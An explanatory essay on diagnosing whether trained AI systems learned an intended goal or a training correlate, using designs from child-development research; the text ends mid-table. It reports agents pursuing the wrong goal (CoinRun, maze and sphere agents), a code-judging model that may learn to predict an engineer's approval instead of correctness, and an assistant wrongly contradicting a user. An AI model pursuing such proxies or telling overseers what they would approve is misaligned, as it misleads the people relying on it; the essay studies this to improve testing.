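# Testing whether an AI system learned the intended cause or a correlate, using methods from child development

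## What is being tested, and why experiments on children bear on it

Developers usually judge a machine-learning system by its score on the task it trained for. But a system with a good score may have learned to respond to the thing its designers cared about, or to something else that accompanied it in training. As long as the two appear together, nobody can tell from the score which one the system learned. Developmental psychologists face the same difficulty with young children. A three-year-old who picks the right block usually can't explain the choice, so psychologists have designed experiments to find the reason without asking the child. Researchers have since given versions of those experiments to machines.

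### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game designed to measure how well an agent performs on levels it has not seen before. The agent is a neural network that takes in the picture on the screen and chooses the next move. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that moves that led to reward become more likely. In each level, a character starts at the far left and has to get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

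Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it earned 10 points and ended the level. They then moved the coin and tested the agents without further training. The agents generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as well as before.

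The coin is the *intended cause*, the feature or goal that the designers meant the system to respond to or pursue. The right-hand end is a *correlate*, a feature that accompanied the intended cause in training but is not what the designers meant. Training in which the two always occur together is *confounded training*. Because the coin sat against the wall and touching it ended the level, the agent had almost no way to reach one without the other during training.

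Counting coins is a poor way to measure this, because a coin in the middle of a level often lies on the way to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent still got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a script that picked at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. They attributed the small difference to the agent's better dodging, and when they watched it play, they saw it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, used a better control. They made the coin invisible, which holds the agent's skill constant, and the same agent earned almost exactly the same reward.

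Langosco and colleagues also varied the training. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the moved coin far more often, and more randomising helped further. This is striking because so little reward was at stake. Going by the script's hit rate, an agent that ignored the coin would miss it in a bit under half of those levels, and so lose roughly 1% of the available reward. Shah and colleagues found that even a narrow range of positions was enough, as agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

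The 2% figure is not a general recipe. In a maze game where a mouse has to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues first fixed the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. They then let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around that corner, and the agent kept using location as its guide until the region was quite large. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect no universal figure. They call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy (a rule for choosing moves) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. The agent cannot learn from such a level that the proxy is wrong. If α is the share of training levels that do distinguish the two goals, and returns range from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing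 levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops within some small distance ε of the best possible average return, and α is no larger than ε, that policy counts as successfully trained. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, which depends on the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever leads it to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data.

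The missing information can be as little as one bit. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm, ACE, to generate two candidate rewards from unrewarded play in the new levels, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person can tell which was meant by looking at one picture for each. With that one bit and some further training on its own estimate of the reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

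### Wrong goal or lost skill

"It learned to go to the end" is itself a guess, and it leaves a second confound unresolved. The agent might have learned to move right, or it might have learned to find the tall wall that the coin always stood beside. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those values. So two parts of one system had learned different correlates of the coin, moving right in the agent's case and the wall in the critic's.

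Shah and colleagues' definition of *goal misgeneralisation* fits these cases best. They count a model as capable of a task in some setting if getting it to do the task well there would take only a little tuning compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, one can view that behaviour as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the feedback in training was correct and the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the test setting, but its behaviour there is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. (Where the reward itself is wrong, the usual term is goal misspecification, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems.) The definition doesn't require the model to contain a representation of a goal, let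 alone a desire. It depends heavily on Shah and colleagues' account of capability, which they call provisional, and there is no agreed measure of how much tuning counts as "a little".

The capability clause separates two kinds of failure. Shah and colleagues illustrate them with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to follow an expert partner who knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner who always took a wrong order, the agent kept its skill, following the partner faultlessly around the obstacles and collecting repeated penalties. The intact skill made the result worse, since a stuck agent would have scored about zero.

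Langosco and colleagues try to measure whether a failing system is pursuing the wrong goal or has lost its way. They compare two explanations of its path through an environment. One is a mixture of agents, each heading for some goal. The other is a mixture of "devices", each a table that gives a move for whatever lies directly ahead. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation if test reward is low and the agent mixture gives the observed paths the higher probability on average. They tested the method in a small grid, on paths they generated to imitate each failure. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths leading to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for the paths of a policy that had lost its way. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and that researchers must choose the list of possible goals in advance.

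In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but correct behaviour if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The agent's training is consistent with both goals, so a tester can judge its choice only if they wrote down the intended cause beforehand.

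### The same fault in classifiers and rats

Classifiers had shown the same fault earlier. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped many such failures under the term *shortcut learning*, meaning reliance on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Their toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer. Someone who had only the first test could not have known whether the network used shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Geirhos and colleagues used a fully connected network and note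 that a convolutional one could not have used this shortcut, so the result does not predict how current image models will behave. It does show that more data from the same source cannot distinguish between rules that give the same answers on that source.

Shah and colleagues would accept calling the star-and-moon network a case of goal misgeneralisation, since they treat misleading correlations in image classification that way. Langosco and colleagues are more hesitant. In reinforcement learning, skill corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works and goal to understanding what is rewarded, but the two can't be separated as cleanly in a classifier. It seems best to keep "goal misgeneralisation" for systems that visibly pursue something.

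Geirhos and colleagues also recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling similar colours apart. Rats have poor colour vision, and these were smelling the paint instead. The source told the story in conversation in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019. Though this is only an anecdote, the problem is common enough in animal research to have a name, unintended cue learning.

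### The child and the box

Suppose a child watches someone put blocks on a toy, one after another, and the toy lights up for some of them. When asked for a block that works, she hands over the right one. She may have inferred that this block makes the toy light up, or she may only have noticed that the block and the light appeared together. She would choose the same block either way, and questioning her won't help much. Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues (2004) remark in *A theory of causal learning in children* that one can hardly ask a three-year-old whether a causal structure is consistent with certain conditional probabilities, and that adults would get such questions wrong too. They borrow their solution from vision research, where researchers show people carefully chosen patterns and find out what they see. To study causal learning, researchers can show a child a carefully chosen pattern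 of events and find out what she concludes.

The standard apparatus is the *blicket detector*, a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called "blickets", are put on it. Gopnik and Sobel (2000) used it with children aged two, three and four in *Detecting blickets*. A later version, in *Investigating the development of causal inference by studying variability*, turned on as soon as an active object touched it and off as soon as the object was removed. The word "blicket" is made up and the machine is new to the child, so she has no prior knowledge of which objects should work. The experimenter can also choose objects whose appearance doesn't reveal which ones are blickets.

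The box is a fake that someone turns on with a hidden remote control, and according to Gopnik and colleagues neither children nor adults guess this. In *Of Blickets, Butterflies, and Baby Dinosaurs*, a second experimenter sat behind the first and did the switching. The researcher can therefore produce any sequence of successes and failures, and knows exactly what evidence each child has had. Strictly speaking, a child who concludes that the blicket turns on the box is mistaken, but the task measures whether her conclusion fits the evidence she has seen.

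*Associative learning* is learning by strengthening or weakening links between events that occur together. In its best-known rule, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, the current strengths of all the cues present on a trial are added up, and the sum is subtracted from the strength the outcome can support (zero if the outcome doesn't occur). Each cue present then changes in strength by a fraction of the difference, while absent cues stay the same. *Causal learning* is inferring which events produce which, so that one can predict the effects of interventions. An *intervention* is an action that directly changes one thing and can affect a second only through the first. According to Gopnik's *Causal Learning* (2024), X is causally related to Y if and only if an intervention to change X will change Y.

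Gopnik and colleagues give the example of a woman who notices that she sleeps badly after drinking wine. The wine may keep her awake, or she may drink wine mainly at parties, where the excitement keeps her awake. She can predict a bad night from the wine without knowing which explanation is true, but to sleep better she needs to know, because giving up wine helps only if the wine is the cause. She could find out by drinking wine alone, or by going to a party and staying sober.

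The two kinds of learning are not as distinct as their definitions suggest. Some psychologists read associative strength as an estimate of causal strength, and Gopnik and colleagues accept that the Rescorla–Wagner rule often recovers the right causal structure, which may be why animals have something like it. They look for clearer evidence of causal knowledge in new interventions, where the learner produces an effect through an action it has never performed or watched.

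Moving the coin in CoinRun was an intervention in this sense, though the experimenters, not the agent, performed it. They changed the coin's position, left the rest of the level alone and checked whether the agent's route changed. It barely did, so the coin's position was not among the causes of where the agent went.

### Two questions

The question of whether a system can infer causes from evidence shown to it now is easily confused with the question of which feature or goal its training instilled. Experiments with the blicket detector mostly address the first. The child sees a few events and answers a question about them, and researchers study how she got from the events to her answer. Goal misgeneralisation concerns the second. The CoinRun agent's evidence was its 200 million steps of training, and at test time it had no new evidence to reason from, so it could only show the habit it had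 already learned.

A good result on one question does not settle the other. A language model might reason impeccably about blickets that a user describes to it and still have a preference from training that it applies without any such reasoning. The agent with the spheres is a borderline case, because Shah and colleagues included its past rewards in what it could observe. An agent that drew the obvious inference from the penalties would have left its partner and explored, but this one kept following, as it had learned to do in training.

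Associative theory may also help with the second question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) presents a model, inspired by associative theory, that predicts which objects an agent will pursue from the sequence of goals it trained on. The blicket experiments are useful mainly for their design. The experimenter knows what evidence the learner has had, and picks a case where the rival explanations of its behaviour make different predictions. Knowing the evidence is easy for an experimenter with a box and a remote control, but a tester who receives a finished model has to reconstruct it from whatever the developer discloses about the training data, or train a model of her own.

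## State the rival explanations and find a trial that separates them

To find such a case, a tester writes down every explanation of the behaviour she can think of and works out what each one predicts. Siegler did this in the 1970s with a balance scale. A child sees weights on pegs at different distances from the middle of a beam, which the experimenter holds still. She has to say whether the left side would fall, the right side would fall or the beam would stay level. Siegler described four rules that children might follow. A child might look only at the number of weights. She might also compare distances, but only when the weights are equal. She might always consider both, and guess when one side has more weight and the other more distance. Or she might multiply weight by distance on each side, which is correct. Schmidt and Ling set out the percentage of right answers that each rule predicts:

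| Problem | Weight only | Distance if weights are equal | Both, guessing on conflict | Weight × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unequal weights, equal distances | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equal weights, unequal distances | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more weight falls | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, side with more distance falls | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
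| Conflict, beam stays level | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

A tester who used only the problems in the top two rows would conclude that every child had mastered the scale. On the problems in the fourth row, a child who starts to consider both dimensions does worse than before, because she now guesses where she used to be right for a bad reason. Her score on any one type of problem can therefore mislead, so the tester has to look at the pattern across types. The table also assumes that each child has a rule and sticks to it. *The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task* (2002) tested that assumption.

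The same procedure works for a trained system:

1. List the features that went with reward, or with the correct label, in training.
2. Write each one as a rival explanation of what the system responds to or pursues.
3. For each candidate test case, note what each rival predicts.
4. Keep the cases where the predictions differ. These are the *diagnostic trials*.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. Suppose also (this part is invented) that all the correct code in the training set had comments and none of the faulty code did. In the table below, a hidden bug is one that the engineer would miss.

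| Test case | Rival 1: correctness (intended) | Rival 2: the engineer's verdict | Rival 3: comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code, with comments (as in training) | correct | correct | correct |
| Obvious bug, no comments (as in training) | faulty | faulty | faulty |
| Hidden bug, with comments | faulty | correct | correct |
| Correct code, no comments | correct | correct | faulty |
| Obvious bug, with comments | faulty | faulty | correct |
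| Hidden bug, no comments | faulty | correct | faulty |

The last four rows are diagnostic, but none is enough alone. If the model passes commented code with a hidden bug, it may be predicting the engineer's verdict or responding to the comments. Correct code without comments distinguishes the two. With two possible answers per case, *k* cases can distinguish at most 2ᵏ rival explanations, even if the system makes no errors. The tester also needs separate evidence that the model can detect the hidden bugs, since a model that can't would pass the buggy code whatever its objective.

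A game or maze may offer several equally good ways to pursue a correlate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level only "possibly" distinguishing if some of the best policies for the proxy goal do badly on the true goal, because others may do well on it. For example, a mouse heading for the corner of a maze might have two equally short routes, one of which passes the cheese. It is safer to keep only levels where every good route to the correlate misses the intended goal.

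### Making the list

Listing the rival explanations is the hardest part, because developers often don't know which features occurred together in their training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for this stage, each meant to teach some behaviour, but each also has incidental features. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Something in the form of the question had triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

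Murray and colleagues built a search tool, SURF, to find such habits. The user describes a type of failure. One language model then writes prompts that combine up to five features from a long list, the target model answers them, and another model scores how badly each answer fails. Features that recur in high-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round. The search produced 75 prompts for each model. Haiku 4.5 responded with an unwarranted contradiction to 52% of its prompts, and the larger Opus 4.5 to 9%. Because the search selects for prompts that cause failures, these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

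A second tool, TURF, traces a failure back to patterns in the training data. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, whose developers have published their data. For a closed model, an outside tester can find features that seem to trigger a behaviour but can't check the training data to see where they came from. SURF also only combines features already on its list, which Murray and colleagues drew from Tülu 3's training prompts. SURF is a good source of rival explanations, but using it doesn't guarantee that the tester has thought of them all.

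### Why good behaviour in training cannot decide

Suppose the code model judges 10,000 new snippets of the two training types without a mistake. This is good evidence that it isn't guessing, but it doesn't help the tester choose among the three rival explanations, because all three predict every answer. To update her odds between two explanations, she multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probability of each answer under one explanation to its probability under the other. That ratio is 1 for every snippet, so her odds are the same after 10,000 snippets as before.

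Friedl and colleagues formalize this by calling a training environment ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every distribution of situations used in training. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal in those situations, it may produce one that pursues the unintended goal in new situations and does very badly on the intended one. Correct feedback doesn't prevent this, because feedback that is correct for one goal is also correct for the other.

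Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this shows only what may happen. It assumes a training method with no bias towards any of the agents that perform equally well. Real methods have an inductive bias, which determines what a system learns from confounded data. That bias may well lead the system to learn the intended cause, but nobody can tell from the training score whether it does.

### Tests of bias and tests of the use of evidence

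The interpretation of a diagnostic trial depends on the training data. If training was fully confounded, the data fit both rules, and the trial is a *test of bias* that shows which rule the learner prefers. If training included cases where the rival rules predicted different answers, the trial is a *test of the use of evidence* that shows whether the learner used those cases.

An agent that trained only with the coin at the right-hand end made no error of causal inference, because getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end each accounted for every reward it had received. A person playing the same levels might guess that the coin mattered, but only from knowing other games, which is also a bias, though a useful one. The agent went wrong only by the standard of what its designers wanted, so its failure is poor evidence that such agents can't learn causes. An agent that still ran past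 the coin after training on thousands of levels with the coin in other places would be much better evidence. After a bad result on the first kind of test, which measures bias, a developer should change the data or start from a learner with a different bias. If an agent fails the second kind, which measures its use of evidence, more similar data may not help.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran both kinds of test on the same material. They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes. In each of 20 tasks, a grammatical feature and a surface feature occurred together in the training sentences. In one task, the main verb ended in "-ing" exactly when "the" came before "a". Each test sentence had one feature without the other. The researchers first checked that each model could learn each feature on its own, and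 discarded the results where it could not.

On fully confounded data, the versions pretrained on between a million and a billion words mostly followed the surface feature. The public version, pretrained on about 30 billion, leaned towards grammar but still often chose the surface feature. Warstadt and colleagues then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones where the features disagreed and the label followed grammar. The billion-word models switched to grammar somewhere between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those with 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the million-word models never fully switched. So most of these models had the wrong bias but could still learn from evidence against it, and the amount of evidence they needed is a measure of how strong the bias was. A failure at 0.1% also counts less against a model than one at 1%, because ignoring ten sentences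 in 10,000 barely lowers its training accuracy.

An agent's bias can be consistent enough to predict its choices. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in a maze, such as a red cross, whose colour and shape always went together. They then offered each agent all 276 possible pairs from 24 objects, most of which it had never seen. Training hadn't taught the agents how to choose between them. Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually counted for more than colour. Langosco and colleagues' maze agent instead favoured colour, preferring a yellow gem to a red line after training on a yellow line. A tester can't assume that a bias found in one system will hold in another, even when the tasks look similar.

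### Reading the result of ten trials

Systems make mistakes, so it is better to write predictions as probabilities. Suppose a tester gives the code model ten different commented snippets with hidden bugs. If the model responds to correctness, she expects it to answer "faulty", the intended choice, with probability 0.9 on each snippet. If it predicts the engineer's verdict, she expects 0.2. She sets both numbers before the test, perhaps from the model's error rate on other tasks. The model then answers "faulty" on seven of the ten snippets.

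Each intended choice multiplies the odds in favour of correctness by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each unintended one multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is therefore

4.5⁷ × 0.125³ ≈ 73.

If the tester thought the two rivals equally likely beforehand, she should now be almost 99% sure that the model responds to correctness.

But seven intended choices out of ten look like strong support for correctness only because the one alternative considered so far makes that result very unlikely. A model that answers at random makes the intended choice with probability 0.5, so the observed sequence has probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, compared with 0.00048 for a model that responds to correctness. If the tester gives all three rivals equal odds at the start, her confidence in correctness falls from 99% to 33%, and random choice gets 67%.

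A mixture of the two original rules fits even better. A model that follows each rule half the time makes the intended choice with probability 0.55, which makes the observed sequence 2.9 times as likely as correctness does. The best-fitting mixture would score higher still, but that comparison is unfair because the tester picks the mixture after seeing the data. Averaged over all possible proportions, the ratio falls to about 2.2, much the same as for random choice.

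More of the same trials would show whether the true rate is nearer 0.9 or 0.5. If the model responds to correctness, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about four trials on average against the engineer's verdict and about 13 against random choice. More trials with hidden bugs would be a slow way to tell random choice from an even mixture, because the predicted rates, 0.5 and 0.55, are so close. The tester can instead use the cases in the top two rows of the table, where the original rivals agree. A mixture should get about 90% of these right, and a random chooser half. Nine right out of ten would favour the mixture by about 40 to 1.

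She should also look at which three snippets went wrong. If all three were in the same programming language, the model may be following one rule for that language and another elsewhere, which a single probability would not show. The multiplication is also valid only if the trials are independent. Ten near-copies of one snippet amount to one trial if the model always answers them the same way.

### How far behaviour predicts behaviour elsewhere

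Testers usually also want to know how a system would behave in settings they can't try. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer could predict about an agent's behaviour in such settings under favourable assumptions. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assume that the model is "grounded", meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions, their outcomes and the utility the agent is maximising, but not its causal model.

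Now suppose that deployment fixes some variable Z at a value z. In training, Z sometimes had that value anyway, and the observer knows how each decision turned out in those cases. In the others, she doesn't know what the agent believes would have happened if Z had been z, so the utility could have been anything from 0 to 1. In the simplest case, where utility is either 0 or 1 and the agent has no other information, the agent's expected utility for decision *d* lies between

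P_d(Y = 1, z) and P_d(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d(z).

Here P_d(Y = 1, z) is the probability in training, given decision *d*, of getting both a good outcome and Z = z. The observer can rule out a decision only if its upper limit is below the lower limit of some alternative. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one.

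Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40% of patients had that level anyway. Patients who had that level and did well made up 40% of everyone given A and 20% of everyone given B. The AI's expected utility is therefore between 0.4 and 1.0 for A, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for B. Because the ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues confirm this with two causal models that both fit everything observed. In one, the expected utility is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. In the other, it is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B.

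Each range is as wide as the share of training cases in which Z had a value other than z. If z is equally common under both decisions, the observer can't rule anything out unless z occurred in more than half of the training cases. In confounded training, the crucial value of Z never occurs, so both ranges run from 0 to 1 and the training record gives no information about the agent's choice.

The ranges can be narrowed if the agent is also grounded in environments where someone has fixed some of the variables that deployment will change. The observer can then use the tightest limits that any environment provides. Suppose deployment fixes two independent features, each at a value that occurred in 40% of training cases. Both values occurred together in 16% of cases, so the range is 0.84 wide. An environment that fixes one of the features narrows it to 0.6, and one that fixes both removes the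 uncertainty.

So there is no standard number of diagnostic settings. Ten settings that vary irrelevant features are less useful than one that combines the features as they will be combined in deployment. If *n* two-valued features can change freely, there are 2ⁿ combinations, and a tester who wants to cover fewer has to assume something about how the features affect one another. Bellot and colleagues show that such assumptions can tighten the bounds. They also prove that an observer who knows only that a variable will change, not how, can't rule out any decision.

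For goal misgeneralisation, the most doubtful assumption is that the observer knows what the agent is maximising. Bellot and colleagues relax it by supposing that the agent pursues a proxy that is usually satisfied when the real objective is. In the medical example, assuming a 90% link lowers the guaranteed minimum for A's advantage over B from −0.4 to −0.64. With no assumed link, the minimum is −1, which gives no information. Friedl and colleagues object that this covers only proxies that stay correlated with the objective under a shift, whereas an agent may acquire a goal that was correlated with the objective only in training. Bellot and colleagues had already argued that they need no knowledge of the link outside training, because the bounds allow for that uncertainty. Even if they are right, the bounds in the example are too wide to rule out either treatment.

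A tester can avoid all these assumptions by observing the system in the new setting, but what she learns may not apply to the next one. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models on small samples of problems that ask how one sentence relates logically to another, then tested them on seven other collections of such problems. One model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then removed the part of each score that performance on the original task could predict. The remaining parts were correlated positively for some pairs of collections and negatively for others, and the pairs differed from model to model. The study used only one task and fairly old models, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. Still, the results are a good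 reason not to base a conclusion on one kind of diagnostic trial.

### Varying several features at once

When one kind of trial can't separate the explanations and testing every combination of features would take too many trials, a tester can vary several features together and analyse all the results jointly. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) do this in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* to infer a system's abilities. Suppose an agent fails to fetch a reward that has gone behind a wall. It may lack object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, or it may have forgotten which wall, or be unable to steer round it. If it does well on other tasks that need memory and steering, it probably lacks object permanence.

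To do this with numbers, the tester specifies how a task's features and the agent's abilities combine to give a probability of success. She multiplies abilities that can't make up for each other, since good steering is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. She starts with no strong view of the agent's abilities, and an algorithm estimates their probable levels from the agent's successes and failures. Burden and colleagues applied this method to 68 entrants in a competition where agents look for rewards in a 3D arena. From 69 tasks that varied the reward's size, distance and position, they estimated each agent's eyesight, navigation and any preference for turning left or right. The turning preference matters most here because it is a tendency rather than an ability.

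Nobody knew the true abilities of those entrants, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. One team invented 30 agents with known ability profiles, and a second team tried to infer the profiles from the agents' results on object-permanence tasks. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly, and was especially good at finding the single weakness in an otherwise able agent. It had trouble when its statistical model left out a relevant factor. For example, one agent had robust object permanence only in tasks with cups, but the model did not include task type, so the team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and was bad at platforms.

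The method also missed the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with a simpler strategy, such as going to where they had last seen the reward. Such rivals matter most in a test for correlates, and estimating abilities more precisely would not have exposed them. The tester has to think of the strategy, add it to the table, and find a task where it would produce different behavior from object permanence, for example one where the reward keeps rolling after it goes out of sight.

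## Supply the deciding evidence: screening-off and backwards blocking

An experimenter with a blicket detector can show a child the evidence that decides between two explanations, then test whether the child uses it. Three designs do this, and they test the use of evidence rather than bias. In the notation below, AB+ means that blocks A and B are on the detector together and it lights up. A− means that A is on the detector alone and it stays off.

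### A block that works and a block that goes along with it

Gopnik, Sobel, Schulz and Glymour ran the simplest design in 2001 with three- and four-year-olds, and Gopnik and colleagues describe it in a later paper. The experimenter told the children that blickets make the machine go. In the "one-cause" task, the children saw block A activate the machine alone, then block B fail to activate it alone, then both blocks together activate it twice. When the experimenter asked whether each block was a blicket, the children said yes 96% of the time for A and 41% for B.

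The machine lit up on two of the three trials with B, so B was correlated with the light. But when A was on the machine, it lit up with or without B, and B alone did not light it. This pattern of evidence, called *screening-off*, shows that one object is correlated with the effect only because another object is present.

A child could also get this right by choosing the block with the better record, since A had worked three times out of three. To control for that, the experimenter in the "two-cause" task put A on the machine alone three times, and it worked each time. She then put B on alone three times, and it failed once and worked twice. The records were the same as before, but children now called B a blicket 81.5% of the time (and A 97%), so they can't have been going by the records alone.

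The 41% may partly reflect a habit of saying yes, which is common at this age. So in a second experiment, 30-month-olds had to choose which of the two blocks was the blicket. They chose A 78% of the time in the one-cause task and 47% in the two-cause task. The 47% is hard to interpret, because children would choose A about half the time whether they thought both blocks were blickets or were just guessing.

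Children might also associate the word "blicket" with the light without thinking that the block makes the light come on. In a third experiment, three- and four-year-olds saw that block A activated the machine and block B did not. While the machine was still playing, the experimenter put B back beside A and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had not seen that removing a block would stop the machine, but 75% of the time they took away only A. When B had also activated the machine on its own, they took away both blocks 50% of the time and only A 12.5% of the time. Gopnik and colleagues know of no equivalent result in research on animal conditioning.

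### Evidence about a block that is off the machine

In screening-off, the child sees B fail when tested alone. Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) left that trial out, so after the joint trials children could learn more about B only from seeing A tested. Three- and four-year-olds first saw a few blocks tested, about half of which were blickets. They then saw two new blocks, A and B, activate the detector together twice (AB+), followed by one trial with A alone.

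In one condition A failed, and concluding from this that B is the cause is called *indirect screening-off*. In the other condition A worked, and coming to doubt B as a result is called *backwards blocking*. The experimenter asked the child whether each block was a blicket, then asked the child to make the machine go.

| Response | A failed alone | A worked alone |
|---|---|---|
| Called A a blicket | 6% | 99% |
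| Called B a blicket | 100% | 31% |
| Put only B on the machine to make it go | 84% | 19% |

B's history was identical in the two conditions, so only A's last trial can explain why children treated B differently. Even the youngest children called B a blicket less often when A had worked (50%) than when it had not (100%). They were not copying the experimenter when they put B on the machine, because she had never put it there alone. However, McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues found such effects in five- and six-year-olds but not in four-year-olds.

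### What the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts

In symbols, the Rescorla–Wagner rule is

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV).

Here V is a cue's strength, α is the learning rate, λ is 1 if the machine lights up and 0 if it doesn't, and ΣV, the total strength of the cues present, is the learner's prediction. Suppose α is 0.25 and both blocks start at zero. On the first AB+ trial, the prediction is 0, so each block gains 0.25. On the second trial, the prediction is 0.5, so each block gains 0.125.

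| After | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First AB+ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second AB+ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Then A+ | 0.531 | 0.375 |
| Or then A− | 0.281 | 0.375 |

B stays at 0.375 in both cases because the rule changes only the cues that are present. A different learning rate would change this value, but B would still be the same in both conditions, whereas the children went from 31% to 100%.

The rule does rank the blocks correctly within each condition. It puts A above B if A worked and below B if A failed. An associative learner would therefore answer correctly both times if asked only which block was more likely to be a blicket, so the tester has to compare B in one condition with B in the other.

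Direct screening-off doesn't separate the two kinds of learning either. At the same learning rate, B ends at 0.28 in the one-cause task and 0.44 in the two-cause task, while A ends above 0.5 in both. Gopnik and colleagues accept that the rule can explain their 2001 results. Those results do rule out a learner that merely counts successes, and the "make it stop" answers show that children applied what they learned to a new action.

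The order of the trials also matters. If A's solo trial comes first, B's strength ends at 0.28 when A works and 0.375 when it fails, so the associative learner now shows a difference in the right direction. Repetition has a similar effect. If the experimenter continues after A's solo trial, alternating AB+ with the same solo trial, then by the sixth further AB+ trial B's strength is 0.26 when A keeps working and 0.70 when A keeps failing. Once A's strength has changed, the joint trials produce new errors, which the rule corrects partly by adjusting B's strength.

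The Rescorla–Wagner rule is gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, applied to the squared error of a simple linear predictor. Developers usually shuffle the training examples and often repeat them, so a learner can reach the right estimate for B without ever revising its estimate for an absent cue.

In later associative models, a cue can lose strength when the outcome occurs without it, so these models can produce backwards blocking. The experiments therefore count against the original rule but not against every associative account.

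### What a Bayesian learner would conclude

In *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths offer a different account, in which the learner starts with a belief about how the detector works. This belief, which they call the activation law, is that the detector lights up if and only if at least one blicket is on it. The rule is *disjunctive* (OR), meaning any one cause is enough, and deterministic, meaning a blicket never fails to activate the detector.

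With two blocks there are four possibilities: neither is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are. Suppose 2 out of 12 blocks are blickets, so that each new block has a 1 in 6 chance of being one, independently of the other. The first column below shows the expected number of pairs of each kind among 36 pairs. Each trial removes the pairs that could not have produced its result.

| | Before any trial | After AB+ | Then A+ | Or then A− |
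|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is a blicket | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
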